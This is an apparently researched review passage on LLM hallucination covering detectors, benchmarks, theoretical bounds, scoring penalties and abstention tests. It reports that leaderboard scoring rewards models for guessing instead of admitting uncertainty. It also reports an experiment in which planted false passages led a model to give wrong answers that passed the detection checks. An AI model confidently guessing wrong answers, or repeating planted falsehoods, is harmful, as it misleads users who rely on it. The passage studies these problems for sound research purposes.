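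1. Compute the score of each of the n false answers, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
2. Choose the share α of false answers that the detector may miss, such as 5%.
3. Set the threshold τ to the score in position (n + 1)α.
4. Flag any new answer whose score is at least τ.

With 99 false answers and α = 5%, τ is the fifth-lowest score. If a new false answer comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score falls below τ only if it takes one of the lowest five places, so the detector has at least a 95% chance of catching the answer.

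If (n + 1)α is not a whole number, the strict guarantee requires rounding it down. Sinha rounds it up, but with 600 examples this lowers the guaranteed rate only from 95% to about 94.8%.

The guarantee does not limit false alarms. If true and false answers have the same scores, the method still flags 95% of the false answers, but it also flags 95% of the true ones. Engineers can limit false alarms instead by calibrating on good items, as Feretzakis and Papaspyridis did with answerable questions and Sun and colleagues did with familiar pictures.

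The guarantee also holds only on average across possible calibration sets, so a particular threshold can do worse. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis split their data in 2,000 ways, aiming for at least 90% of answerable questions to pass. An average of 91% passed, but the share reached 90% in only 61% of the splits and was 77% or lower in the worst 2.5%. Each calibration set had only about 50 answerable questions, and the share would vary less with larger sets.

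The guarantee also does not apply to each kind of error separately. If 10% of false answers contain wrong dates, a detector could miss half of those, catch everything else and still have a 95% detection rate. The guarantee may fail altogether if the company switches to another language model or adds documents on a new subject, because new false answers may score differently from the old ones.

### False alarms on four test sets

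Sinha used four collections of true and false answers. The table shows the results with the target detection rate set to 95%.

| Test set | Origin of the false answers | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | Falsehoods written by ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Errors by six language models | 94.5% | 88% |
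| WikiBio | Errors in biographies by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |

Swapped answers were easy to detect because they were about something else. Their average score was 0.49, compared with 0.11 for true answers. On HaluEval, the averages were 0.33 for false answers and 0.30 for true ones. Catching 95% of the false answers required a threshold of 0.06, which also flagged every true answer.

A larger OpenAI embedding model also had a false-alarm rate of 100% on HaluEval. A pair of stronger entailment models had a false-alarm rate of 57% while detecting 93% of hallucinations. That false-alarm rate is still too high for most uses, but the result shows that entailment models can detect differences that embeddings miss.

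Accepting a lower detection rate did not help the embeddings much. At a detection rate of 81%, the false-alarm rate was still 90%, and at 67% it was about 78%. The detector therefore flagged a larger share of true answers than of false ones, so flagging answers at random would have worked better. The 78% figure also contradicts Sinha's conclusion that the false-alarm rate stays above 90% at every setting.

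### Whether HaluEval's errors are real

The study is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and some of its claims go beyond the evidence. It describes the HaluEval answers as "real" hallucinations, in contrast to the artificial swapped answers. But Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) made the false answers in *HaluEval* on purpose, by giving ChatGPT a question, the right answer and a supporting text, and telling it to act as a "hallucination answer generator". In their example, the right answer is U.S. Highway 60 and the false one is U.S. Highway 70.

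ChatGPT wrote two false answers to each question, and a second prompt had it choose the more plausible one. The errors therefore came from a language model, but one prompted to produce them, and choosing the more plausible answer probably makes them harder to detect than ordinary errors. HaluEval also contains 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses that people checked for errors, but Sinha describes using false answers paired with correct ones, which fits the answers ChatGPT was prompted to falsify.

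False answers in HaluEval also tend to be longer than correct ones, so TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, advises researchers not to use the benchmark. In the question-answering part, labeling every answer of more than 27 characters false gives an accuracy of 93.3% without checking any facts. Length could also help explain why the embeddings did worse than chance. The embedding of a one- or two-word correct answer may be far from that of a whole paragraph, while a longer false answer can repeat more of the paragraph's words.

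RAGTruth is better evidence because models made its errors during ordinary tasks and people labelled them. The sample had only 65 true responses, but the lower end of Sinha's 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate is still 77%. The WikiBio figure is much less certain because only about 20 of the 238 biographies had no errors. If 10 of 20 were false alarms, the 95% interval would run from about 30% to 70%.

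False answers had the higher reported average score on both WikiBio (0.16 against 0.07) and HaluEval (0.33 against 0.30), although Sinha also claims that the direction of the scores reversed between the two.

Sinha also argues that newer models make more plausible errors, so similarity will become less useful as models improve. Comparing GPT-3's biographies with HaluEval can't establish this, because HaluEval's errors were designed to be plausible. On RAGTruth, the false-alarm rate was between 86% and 89% for all three model families. The prediction may still be right, but it needs to be tested on spontaneous errors from older and newer models doing the same task.

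### Language models as judges

A language-model judge receives a document and an answer and decides whether the document supports the answer. Sinha tested one on 200 HaluEval examples, asking it to output only "faithful" or "hallucination". The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model than the GPT-4 named in the abstract. It caught 67% of the false answers. The paper gives its false-alarm rate as 7% in the main text and 11% in an appendix.

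At the same detection rate, the embeddings had a false-alarm rate of about 78%. If 100 of 1,000 answers were false, both methods would catch 67, but the judge would raise 63 false alarms and the embeddings 702. About half of the judge's flags would be correct, compared with 9% for the embeddings.

The judge still missed a third of the false answers, and Sinha reports no judge results for RAGTruth or WikiBio, where the errors were more realistic. The judge cost about 10 cents per 1,000 answers, so cost is a weak reason to use embeddings instead.

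Entailment models need even less computation, but their results vary. In *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, the AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers was between 0.50 and 0.64, partly because the program that turned each question and answer into a statement sometimes produced ungrammatical ones. In *Signed but Steerable*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis used an entailment model to screen document updates for altered facts. The AUROC was 0.18, far worse than guessing, because the model classified near-copies with a changed fact as supported by the original.

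### Translations detached from their source

Similarity has worked much better in machine translation. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) studied 3,415 German-to-English translations that professional annotators had labelled. They defined a hallucination as a severe error in which the translation is partly or wholly detached from the source. For example, a sentence about the view from a window might become "The staff were very friendly and helpful".

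They compared each source sentence with its translation using LaBSE and LASER, two embedding models that place sentences from different languages in the same space. The table gives the AUROC for these two similarity scores and two other scores.

| Score | All hallucinations | Fully detached translations |
|---|---|---|
| Probability assigned by the translator | 0.830 | 0.935 |
| LASER similarity | 0.794 | 0.912 |
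| LaBSE similarity | 0.917 | 0.985 |
| Entailment in both directions | 0.909 | 0.987 |

LaBSE clearly outperformed the translator's own probabilities, but LASER did worse than them. Dale and colleagues attribute the difference to LaBSE's training in ranking translations, which is close to the task here. When each method was set to catch 90% of hallucinations, about 26% of LaBSE's flags were correct, compared with 14% for the translator's probabilities. The annotators had worked only on translations that earlier methods had flagged as suspicious, so hallucinations were more common in this sample than in everyday use.

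These results are compatible with Sinha's. A fully detached translation resembles a swapped answer because both are about something else. LaBSE and LASER both failed to detect most of the smaller translation errors, which are more like a wrong date in an answer. Alansari and Luqman call embedding-based detectors robust at capturing differences in meaning, but that seems true only of large differences.

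### Similarity inside the model

Similarity may be more informative when researchers measure it inside the language model. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*, Li, Han and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer questions about films from a list of facts such as "Conspiracy, release year, 2001". They measured the cosine similarity between the model's internal representation of each answer token and the closest fact, then averaged the scores. Unsupported answers tended to score lower. A detector that combined this score with attention patterns and simple features, such as punctuation, did better than the confidence and similarity methods they compared it with.

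However, the experiment used facts found by tracing the shortest path between the question and the correct answer. A deployed system doesn't have the correct answer, so it could not choose facts this way. The experiment suggests that the model's internal state contains useful information, but it does not show how well the detector would work in practice.

### Answers supported by false documents

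Even a perfect test of whether the documents support an answer would not show that the answer is true, because the documents may be wrong. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis took 30 questions that a model had answered correctly and added five short passages for each, all asserting the same wrong answer. The model then answered none of the 30 correctly and gave the planted answer to 14. Thirteen of those 14 answers passed the query threshold, the entailment check and a check that the answer appeared in a retrieved passage.

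## Why chatbots guessed a dissertation title

A hallucination here is a false statement of fact. Chatbots often answer questions without any documents to draw on. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and none searched the web.

| Model | Title given | University and year given |
|---|---|---|
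| GPT-4o | Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning | Carnegie Mellon, 2002 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning | Harvard, 2005 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games | MIT, 2007 |

All three titles were wrong, and so were the years. The dissertation dates from 2001. *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary from OpenAI, where most of the researchers worked, describes a single chatbot that gave three different wrong titles.

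The researchers also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to give the date only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

### Unfamiliar queries and unknown facts

An unfamiliar query differs from the training data in wording or subject, whereas an unknown fact is one the model cannot reliably reproduce, even when the question is ordinary. The question about Kalai's dissertation is worded like many others, so its embedding probably lies close to those of questions the model answers correctly. Replacing one researcher's name with another barely moves the embedding, but it can change whether the model answers correctly.

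A similarity threshold on the query would therefore probably not flag this question without also flagging many harmless ones. A threshold on the answer would do no better, because all three titles sound like real dissertations in Kalai's field. Nobody seems to have run this exact test. The closest is the word-sequence count by Zhang, Gotti and colleagues, which predicted wrong answers poorly.

Conversely, a good model might well answer an unfamiliar query correctly, such as a question about Einstein's birthday that is full of typos and written half in Latin.

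### From writing text to classifying it

Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token. They prove that pretraining leads to errors even if every training text is true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give the fullest version of the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

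The proof links writing valid text to a simpler task, which is deciding whether a given text is valid:

1. Divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The model assigns each text x a probability p̂(x), and its error rate, err, is the total probability it assigns to E.
2. Build a test in which half the items come from the training distribution, so they are valid, and half are errors chosen at random.
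3. Use the model as a classifier. Label x as valid if p̂(x) > 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and as an error otherwise.
4. Let err_iiv be the share of test items that this classifier mislabels. The letters stand for "is it valid".

The result is

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The second term is small if there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures a weak kind of calibration. It is the difference between the shares of the model's output and of the training distribution that lie above the cut-off.

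The factor of 2 comes from treating the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. The classifier labels a false text as valid only if the model gives that text a probability above 1/|E|. The text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

The classifier can also label valid texts as errors. Suppose these mislabeled texts make up 30% of the training distribution, and hence 15% of the test. If δ is zero, 30% of the model's output also lies below the cut-off. Each valid text there has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid texts can account for only a little of that 30%, and the rest must be errors.

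The bound can be very close to a model's actual error rate, as it is for an unknown birthday. If the training data never mention a person's birthday, a sensible model assigns each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date as an error. It is wrong only about the true date, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. With δ = 0, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

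Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model put too much or too little of its probability above the cut-off, rescaling those probabilities would reduce the training loss, so a model flexible enough to rescale them should end up with a δ close to zero.

### Facts that appear only once

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate to estimate how many will be missing from the training data. This rate is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. The general bound does not provide such an estimate.

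Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of these are the only mention of a particular person's birthday, perhaps in an obituary. The singleton rate is then 20%.

If one removed a random statement from this collection, there would be a 20% chance that no other statement gave that person's birthday. The next statement from the same source should have about the same chance of concerning somebody new. An estimator devised by Alan Turing uses this idea. The number of birthdays that appear only once indicates how many other facts are missing. The model could memorise the birthdays that appear once, so they are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong.

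A calibrated model produces birthdays for new people about as often as the source does. It can only guess their birthdays at random, so it gets about 364 out of 365 wrong. With new people making up 20% of the birthdays, its overall error rate is about 0.20 × 364/365, or 19.9%.

The formal theorem is slightly weaker. With at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With N = 100 million and |E_c| = 364, the guaranteed error rate is about 18%, minus δ. With a million examples it is only about 8%, so "at least 20%" is a good approximation only for very large collections. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is, with the same probability, no higher than about 20.1% in the first case, so the estimate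 is not far too low either.

The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, relies on the fact that training gives no information about an unseen birthday. One can therefore treat the true date as if it were drawn at random after training. No matter how the classifier has labelled the 365 dates, it will be right half the time on average.

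### What the bound assumes

The theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors, that there is only one way to state each fact, and that the right answers are random and unrelated to one another. It also assumes that users' questions come from the same distribution as those in the training data, which Kalai and colleagues admit is unrealistic. They expect more errors if these conditions fail, though they don't prove it for every case.

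Calibration is the most important assumption. A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, because abstention counts as valid. If 5% of the training examples are abstentions, all of this model's output lies above the cut-off, compared with 5% of the training distribution, so δ is 0.95. The classifier rejects every real answer, so 2 × err_iiv is also 0.95. The two terms cancel, and the bound allows an error rate of zero. The bound similarly allows zero errors for a model that only repeats sentences from its training data.

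These models avoid errors by doing badly at the task of pretraining, which is to match the distribution of text. If the training data contained more abstentions, a calibrated model would abstain more often, but it would still make up answers for some of the facts it lacked. The argument doesn't show that a finished chatbot has to hallucinate, because later training can make it abstain more often than its pretraining texts do, though this makes it less calibrated in this sense.

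The singleton rate is also a doubtful explanation for the dissertation title. Kalai and colleagues point out that publications usually appear in many places, such as personal web pages and reference lists, yet models often invent them. If a title appears repeatedly, the singleton bound does not apply to it, so birthdays are a better example of the theorem than the dissertation is. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database would.

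Their general bound also covers models that are badly suited to a task. A trigram model, an old design, predicts each word from only the previous two. After "completely out of", it therefore cannot use the "She" or "He" at the start of the sentence to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If both openings are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time, however much data it is trained on.

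### Experiments with rare facts

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the prediction by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They first trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 facts about films. As the share of facts that appeared once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. That is half the slope the singleton rate alone would suggest, but it fits the bound because the models also became less well calibrated.

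They then fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies. Hallucinations were again rarer when fewer facts appeared only once. In one model, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training cut hallucinations by about 40% without lowering accuracy. The repetition made the model overconfident about those biographies, so it produced uncertain ones less often.

The trick was less effective in the two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to modern chatbots. Repetition at the start of training reduced hallucinations by 8% to 10%, while repetition at the end increased them. These experiments support the link between rare facts, calibration and hallucination, but the best way to use it seems to depend on the model.

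### Why guessing survives later training

After pretraining, companies train their models further to make them more helpful and accurate. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after this stage partly because of how developers score them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability q of being right therefore has an expected score of q, so even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining earns 0.

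Of the ten tests examined from popular leaderboards, only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even on WildBench, an abstention could score lower than a fairly helpful answer that contained false statements.

On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini, also from OpenAI, answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made more than three times as many errors. If each correct answer added one point and each error subtracted one, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 per 100 questions and o4-mini −56.2.

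The two models could answer about the same share of questions, despite their difference in accuracy. When both were instructed to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% correctly and o4-mini 20.2%.

### A penalty that sets a confidence target

A penalty for errors can make abstention worthwhile. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. The expected score for answering is

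q − L(1 − q),

which is positive only if q > L/(1 + L). To make answering pay only above a chosen confidence t, set L/(1 + L) = t and solve for L, which gives L = t/(1 − t).

For a target of t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. The table compares the expected score for answering under the two rules.

| Probability of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/365 (random birthday) | 0.003 | −2.99 |
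| 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

A target of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1, and a target of 0.9 requires a penalty of 9. Giving 1 point for a right answer, t points for an abstention and 0 for an error creates the same incentives, because it only shifts and rescales the scores.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. Kalai and colleagues add that evaluators should state the scoring in the question itself, which they call an "open rubric". A model could then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

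### Whether new scoring would change the models

Changing a test does not by itself change any model, but Kalai and colleagues say that developers use test scores to choose data, methods and models. They argue that if a test rewards guessing, developers will be less willing to adopt anything that reduces guessing.

To illustrate this, they tried a simple remedy on four models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, then checked whether its answers agreed, and the system abstained if they did not. The table shows the average score per question with and without this check.

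| Model | Accuracy, no check | Accuracy, with check | Stated penalty of 1, no check | Stated penalty of 1, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check reduced errors in every model, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it, and would adopt it only if scoring included a penalty of 1. All four models also scored better with the check when the penalty was unstated, so the incentive seems to come mainly from the penalty and not from announcing it.

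Stating the penalty in the question has a separate benefit, because models can respond to it without retraining. GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 when the penalty was hidden to 0.18 when it was stated, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22.

Kalai and colleagues also report that the remedy slightly improved accuracy when the question stated that errors carried no penalty. But in that condition they replaced the check with a step that picked the better of the two answers, so the gain came from a second attempt rather than from abstention.

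The experiment shows which choice a score would favour, but companies may choose differently because tests are not their only incentive. *Worth Reading* (2026) suggests that a model that admits ignorance is bad for business. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state how confident an answer should be. Even a model that follows stated penalties perfectly would therefore need some way to judge the stakes of an ordinary question, since an invented acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift.

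### Training models on confidence targets

Developers can also use the penalty directly as a training reward. The first results were poor. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems, each with a random target t in the prompt and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for errors. The model abstained more as training went on, but it did so at about the same rate for every target, even when errors carried no penalty.

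They had more success training the model to state a confidence p with each answer. A separate rule then withholds the answer if p is below the user's target. Averaging the reward over all targets from 0 to 1 gives 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability q, the expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p = q, so overstating or understating confidence lowers the model's expected reward.

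When the model withheld low-confidence answers on difficult mathematics problems, its ratio of right to wrong answers improved by 0.806 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. On SimpleQA, the model's confidence was about as well calibrated as that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its training covered only mathematics and it got far fewer questions right.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why the direct method failed. The training program generates several answers to each question, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation. Suppose four of eight answers are right and four are wrong. With a penalty of 1, the rewards are 1 and −1, and this step leaves them unchanged. With a penalty of 9, the rewards are 1 and −9. Their average is −4 and their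 standard deviation is 5, so they also become 1 and −1, and the larger penalty makes no difference.

The size of the penalty can still matter if a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, but such groups were rare. He and colleagues therefore stopped dividing by the standard deviation. They also gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets to keep the largest penalties from dominating. This scaling does not change when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining, because it multiplies all the rewards for a given target by the same positive number.

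With these changes, a single 4-billion-parameter model learned to follow different targets. Across eight tests, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased abstentions from about 19% to 49% of questions, and accuracy on the answered questions from about 68% to 81%. Models trained by the earlier method hardly responded to the target. This is good evidence that scoring can change a model's behaviour, at least when the scoring is part of training.

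*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that moderate rewards for abstention could greatly reduce wrong answers without severely reducing performance, especially in larger models.

### Whether the confidence is accurate enough

The rule works only if the model is well calibrated. Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answers but only 60% are right. With a target of 0.75, it will answer, and its average score will be 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, much worse than abstaining.

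In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9 without the consistency check, so each would have scored higher by never answering. Telling the models the penalty made them abstain more, but not nearly enough.

Training helps less with obscure facts than the pooled results suggest. He and colleagues also trained a model with 30 billion parameters and measured how far its accuracy fell, on average, below ten targets from 0 to 0.9. The shortfall was only 0.1 percentage points with all eight tests pooled, but 36.8 points on SimpleQA. A model with ordinary training fell short by 37.2 points on SimpleQA.

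The training still helped on SimpleQA because the model gave fewer wrong answers. Its average score rose from −0.309 to −0.132, still below the 0 that constant abstention would score. But the answers it gave were hardly more reliable. He and colleagues suggest that errors on such questions often reflect missing knowledge, so confidence can do little to separate questions the model can answer from those it cannot. Questions about dissertation titles are of this kind, so confidence targets are currently weakest where the problem is most obvious. A model's internal signals may provide better estimates (see the case of invented concepts and unanswerable questions).

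### Guess, hallucination or confabulation

In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander objects that "hallucination" makes AI errors sound like madness. He compares them to guesses in an exam. A student who has no idea who negotiated a treaty could write "John Smith" and occasionally be right, but most would be too embarrassed to try. Embarrassment doesn't stop a model, and in his account its training rewards right guesses without punishing wrong ones.

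That account fits the scoring argument better than it fits pretraining. As one reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out, a model in pretraining assigns probabilities to possible next tokens rather than committing to one, and its loss is higher the less probability it gave to the actual next token. Pretraining therefore already penalizes confident mistakes, and it is unclear what an extra penalty for guessing would mean there.

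Other readers preferred "confabulation", the psychiatric term for producing false memories without intending to deceive. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses it for answers that are given without enough knowledge and so are arbitrary or change when the question is repeated. The three birthdays from DeepSeek-V3 fit this description well. One reader defended "hallucination", arguing that a model does nothing knowingly, and suspected that a new word would help clean up a bad reputation. *Worth Reading* makes nearly the opposite complaint, that "hallucination" already shields AI companies, since people are not usually responsible for what they hallucinate.

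"Guess" is a good word for an answer about an unknown fact, but not for every error in this field. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The question contained all the information needed to answer it, and the model probably failed because it processes tokens instead of letters. "Guess" also doesn't fit the error when a summariser outputs "All images are copyrighted" for an article about a potato crisp.

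Kalai still uses the older word, "hallucination". In a March 2026 lecture, recorded in Horokh and Rizzo's *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (2026), he defined it as false information that a language model outputs. This definition applies whatever the cause, but it excludes true statements that are unsupported.

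## Abstention on invented concepts and unanswerable questions

Training on confidence targets helps least with obscure facts, and it is often hard to tell which of those facts a model has learned. Asking about things that don't exist avoids this problem, since no model can have learned facts about them. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) contains 62,411 terms and names invented for this purpose. A model passes if it abstains, for example by answering that the thing may not exist. An answer that treats the thing as real counts as a hallucination, which here means a statement that the facts do not support.

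### How to invent a concept

Jung and Gonen's program made technical terms by splitting real words and joining the pieces, so "enteric" and "macromolecule" became "entermolecule". It then replaced half the words of a real term, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". It made names by combining a common pattern with a rarer phrase from the same category. "Methods in" and "Intelligent Human" formed the conference name "Methods in Intelligent Human", and "Battle for" and "Wagner" formed the historical event "Battle for Wagner".

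The program then searched for each result in a collection of over 2.3 trillion tokens of web pages, books, academic papers and other text, and discarded anything that appeared there. This search misses some real concepts, including any coined after the collection ends in 2023.

It also can't show whether an unused phrase makes sense. One invented term is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a drug that can damage the skin, so a model could reasonably infer that the term means a skin reaction to it. An answer that stated this without a caveat would still count as a hallucination. Human raters also found the invented names less specific than rare real ones, rating them 2.6 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.6 for the real names. The reported hallucination rates are therefore probably somewhat too high.

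Jung and Gonen asked whether each thing exists, what it means, when it began or happened, and where. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, to classify each response as an abstention or not. On a sample of 120 responses, its labels matched those of four human annotators at least as well as the annotators' labels matched one another.

### Abstention rates by model

The table shows how often six fairly small models abstained on the full set. For the first question, answering that the thing does not exist counts as an abstention.

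| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 86% | 99% | 96% | 93% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95% | 89% | 91% | 89% | 91% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 95% | 86% | 91% | 86% | 90% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 92% | 75% | 87% | 79% | 83% |
| Mistral 7B | 77% | 49% | 76% | 61% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 54% | 13% | 23% | 16% | 27% |

Models did worse when the question assumed the concept existed. The clearest example is GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model that Jung and Gonen tested on a sample of 2,260 concepts. At its lowest reasoning level, it accepted about 4% of the invented terms as real when asked directly, but when asked where a term came from or was used, it answered as if the term were real 73% of the time.

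Developers could therefore have a model check that something exists before answering other questions about it. Jung and Gonen did not test this, and it would do little for Gemma 3, which accepted nearly half of the invented concepts as real even when asked directly.

Larger models were not reliably better. On the same sample, Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained on 86% of questions about terms but only 68% of questions about names. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 hallucinated on 5% of questions about names, while the 70-billion-parameter version hallucinated on 21%. Specialised training had mixed effects. A medical version of Gemma 3 hallucinated on 47% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general version. But a legal version of Mistral hallucinated on 90% of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 64% for its general version.

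Reasoning models mostly did worse than the others. Jung and Gonen note that AbstentionBench, a broader test covering many kinds of unanswerable question, also found that training models to reason makes them worse at abstaining. More reasoning before answering seemed to help GPT-OSS 20B, which hallucinated less at its medium reasoning level than at its lowest. But at the medium level it often ran out of space before answering, finishing only 25% of the questions about where a term came from, and the scores cover only completed answers.

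The newest models in these tests date from 2025, and none of them could search the web. Jung and Gonen observed that a search often helps commercial chatbots abstain, because it finds nothing about an invented concept. A search helps less with a rare real concept, because it may return a few matches that the model then embellishes.

### Rare and common concepts

A model could score perfectly on invented concepts by abstaining on everything, so Jung and Gonen also asked the same questions about common and rare real concepts. Common concepts appeared at least 500 times in the text collection, and rare ones at most 15 times.

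The three models at the top of the table also tended to abstain more on common concepts, so part of their success comes from abstaining more often in general. Some of these abstentions were reasonable because they pointed out that the concept has no single date or place. Responses of that kind made up a larger share of the abstentions on common concepts.

Abstention on invented concepts predicted abstention on rare ones fairly well. Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of concept, the correlation between the two was 0.755, compared with 0.322 between invented and common concepts. Jung and Gonen conclude that invented concepts can stand in for rare ones, which are harder to test because few people can check the answers.

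This is reasonable for studying when a model abstains, but not for estimating how often it is wrong. They did not measure the accuracy of the answers about rare concepts. Abstaining is always right when a concept is invented, but when the concept is real and rare, the model may be withholding a correct answer.

### False information inside an abstention

An abstention can still mislead the user. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstentions by hand and found that 23 made specific claims about related things. Eleven of those 23, or 17.2% of the 64, contained false information. With so few examples, the true share could plausibly be from about 10% to 28%.

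Qwen 3 8B's response about the invented "Delta Air train crash" first expressed doubt that the event was real, then described a 2017 incident in which a train derailment near Atlanta's airport briefly grounded a Delta plane. A program that only records whether the model abstained would count this response as a success, as would the main scores in PhantomBench.

### How often current models guess

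Most people ask chatbots about real things. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on facts from business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. Its "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions).

The rate is how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to give a correct answer. In October 2026 it was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort. Artificial Analysis' October results put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 50% at maximum effort. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%, also at maximum effort.

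A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are wrong. Suppose two invented models each receive 1,000 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 900 | 400 |
| Wrong answers | 60 | 120 |
| Abstentions | 40 | 480 |
| Hallucination rate | 60% | 20% |
| Share of given answers that are wrong | 6% | 23% |

Model A has three times the hallucination rate of model B but gives half as many wrong answers, because there are far fewer questions it can't answer. The rate is calculated only over the questions a model can't answer, and a more accurate model has fewer of these. GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy was second only to Claude Fable 5.2's, so its 59% hallucination rate applies to a smaller share of the questions than most models' rates do.

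Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If a is the share of right answers and h is the hallucination rate, the net score is 100 × (a − h(1 − a)). Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 therefore implies that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Claude Opus 5.5's net score of 48 implies about 65% right and 17% wrong.

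Gemini 4 Carbon's low rate therefore reflects fewer wrong answers, but the model also gives about 7 fewer right answers per 100 questions. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Claude Opus 5.5 scores higher if errors carry no penalty. With a penalty of 9 points per error, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about +18 per 100 questions and Claude Opus 5.5 about −90.

Models have improved on this test. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of 40 models had a positive net score when the first version came out, and the best scored 13. The best score is now 54, even though the revised version dropped the easiest questions. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Because the questions changed in October,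 it is hard to tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra, at 59%, hallucinates more than GPT-6 Astra.

### Where the model decides

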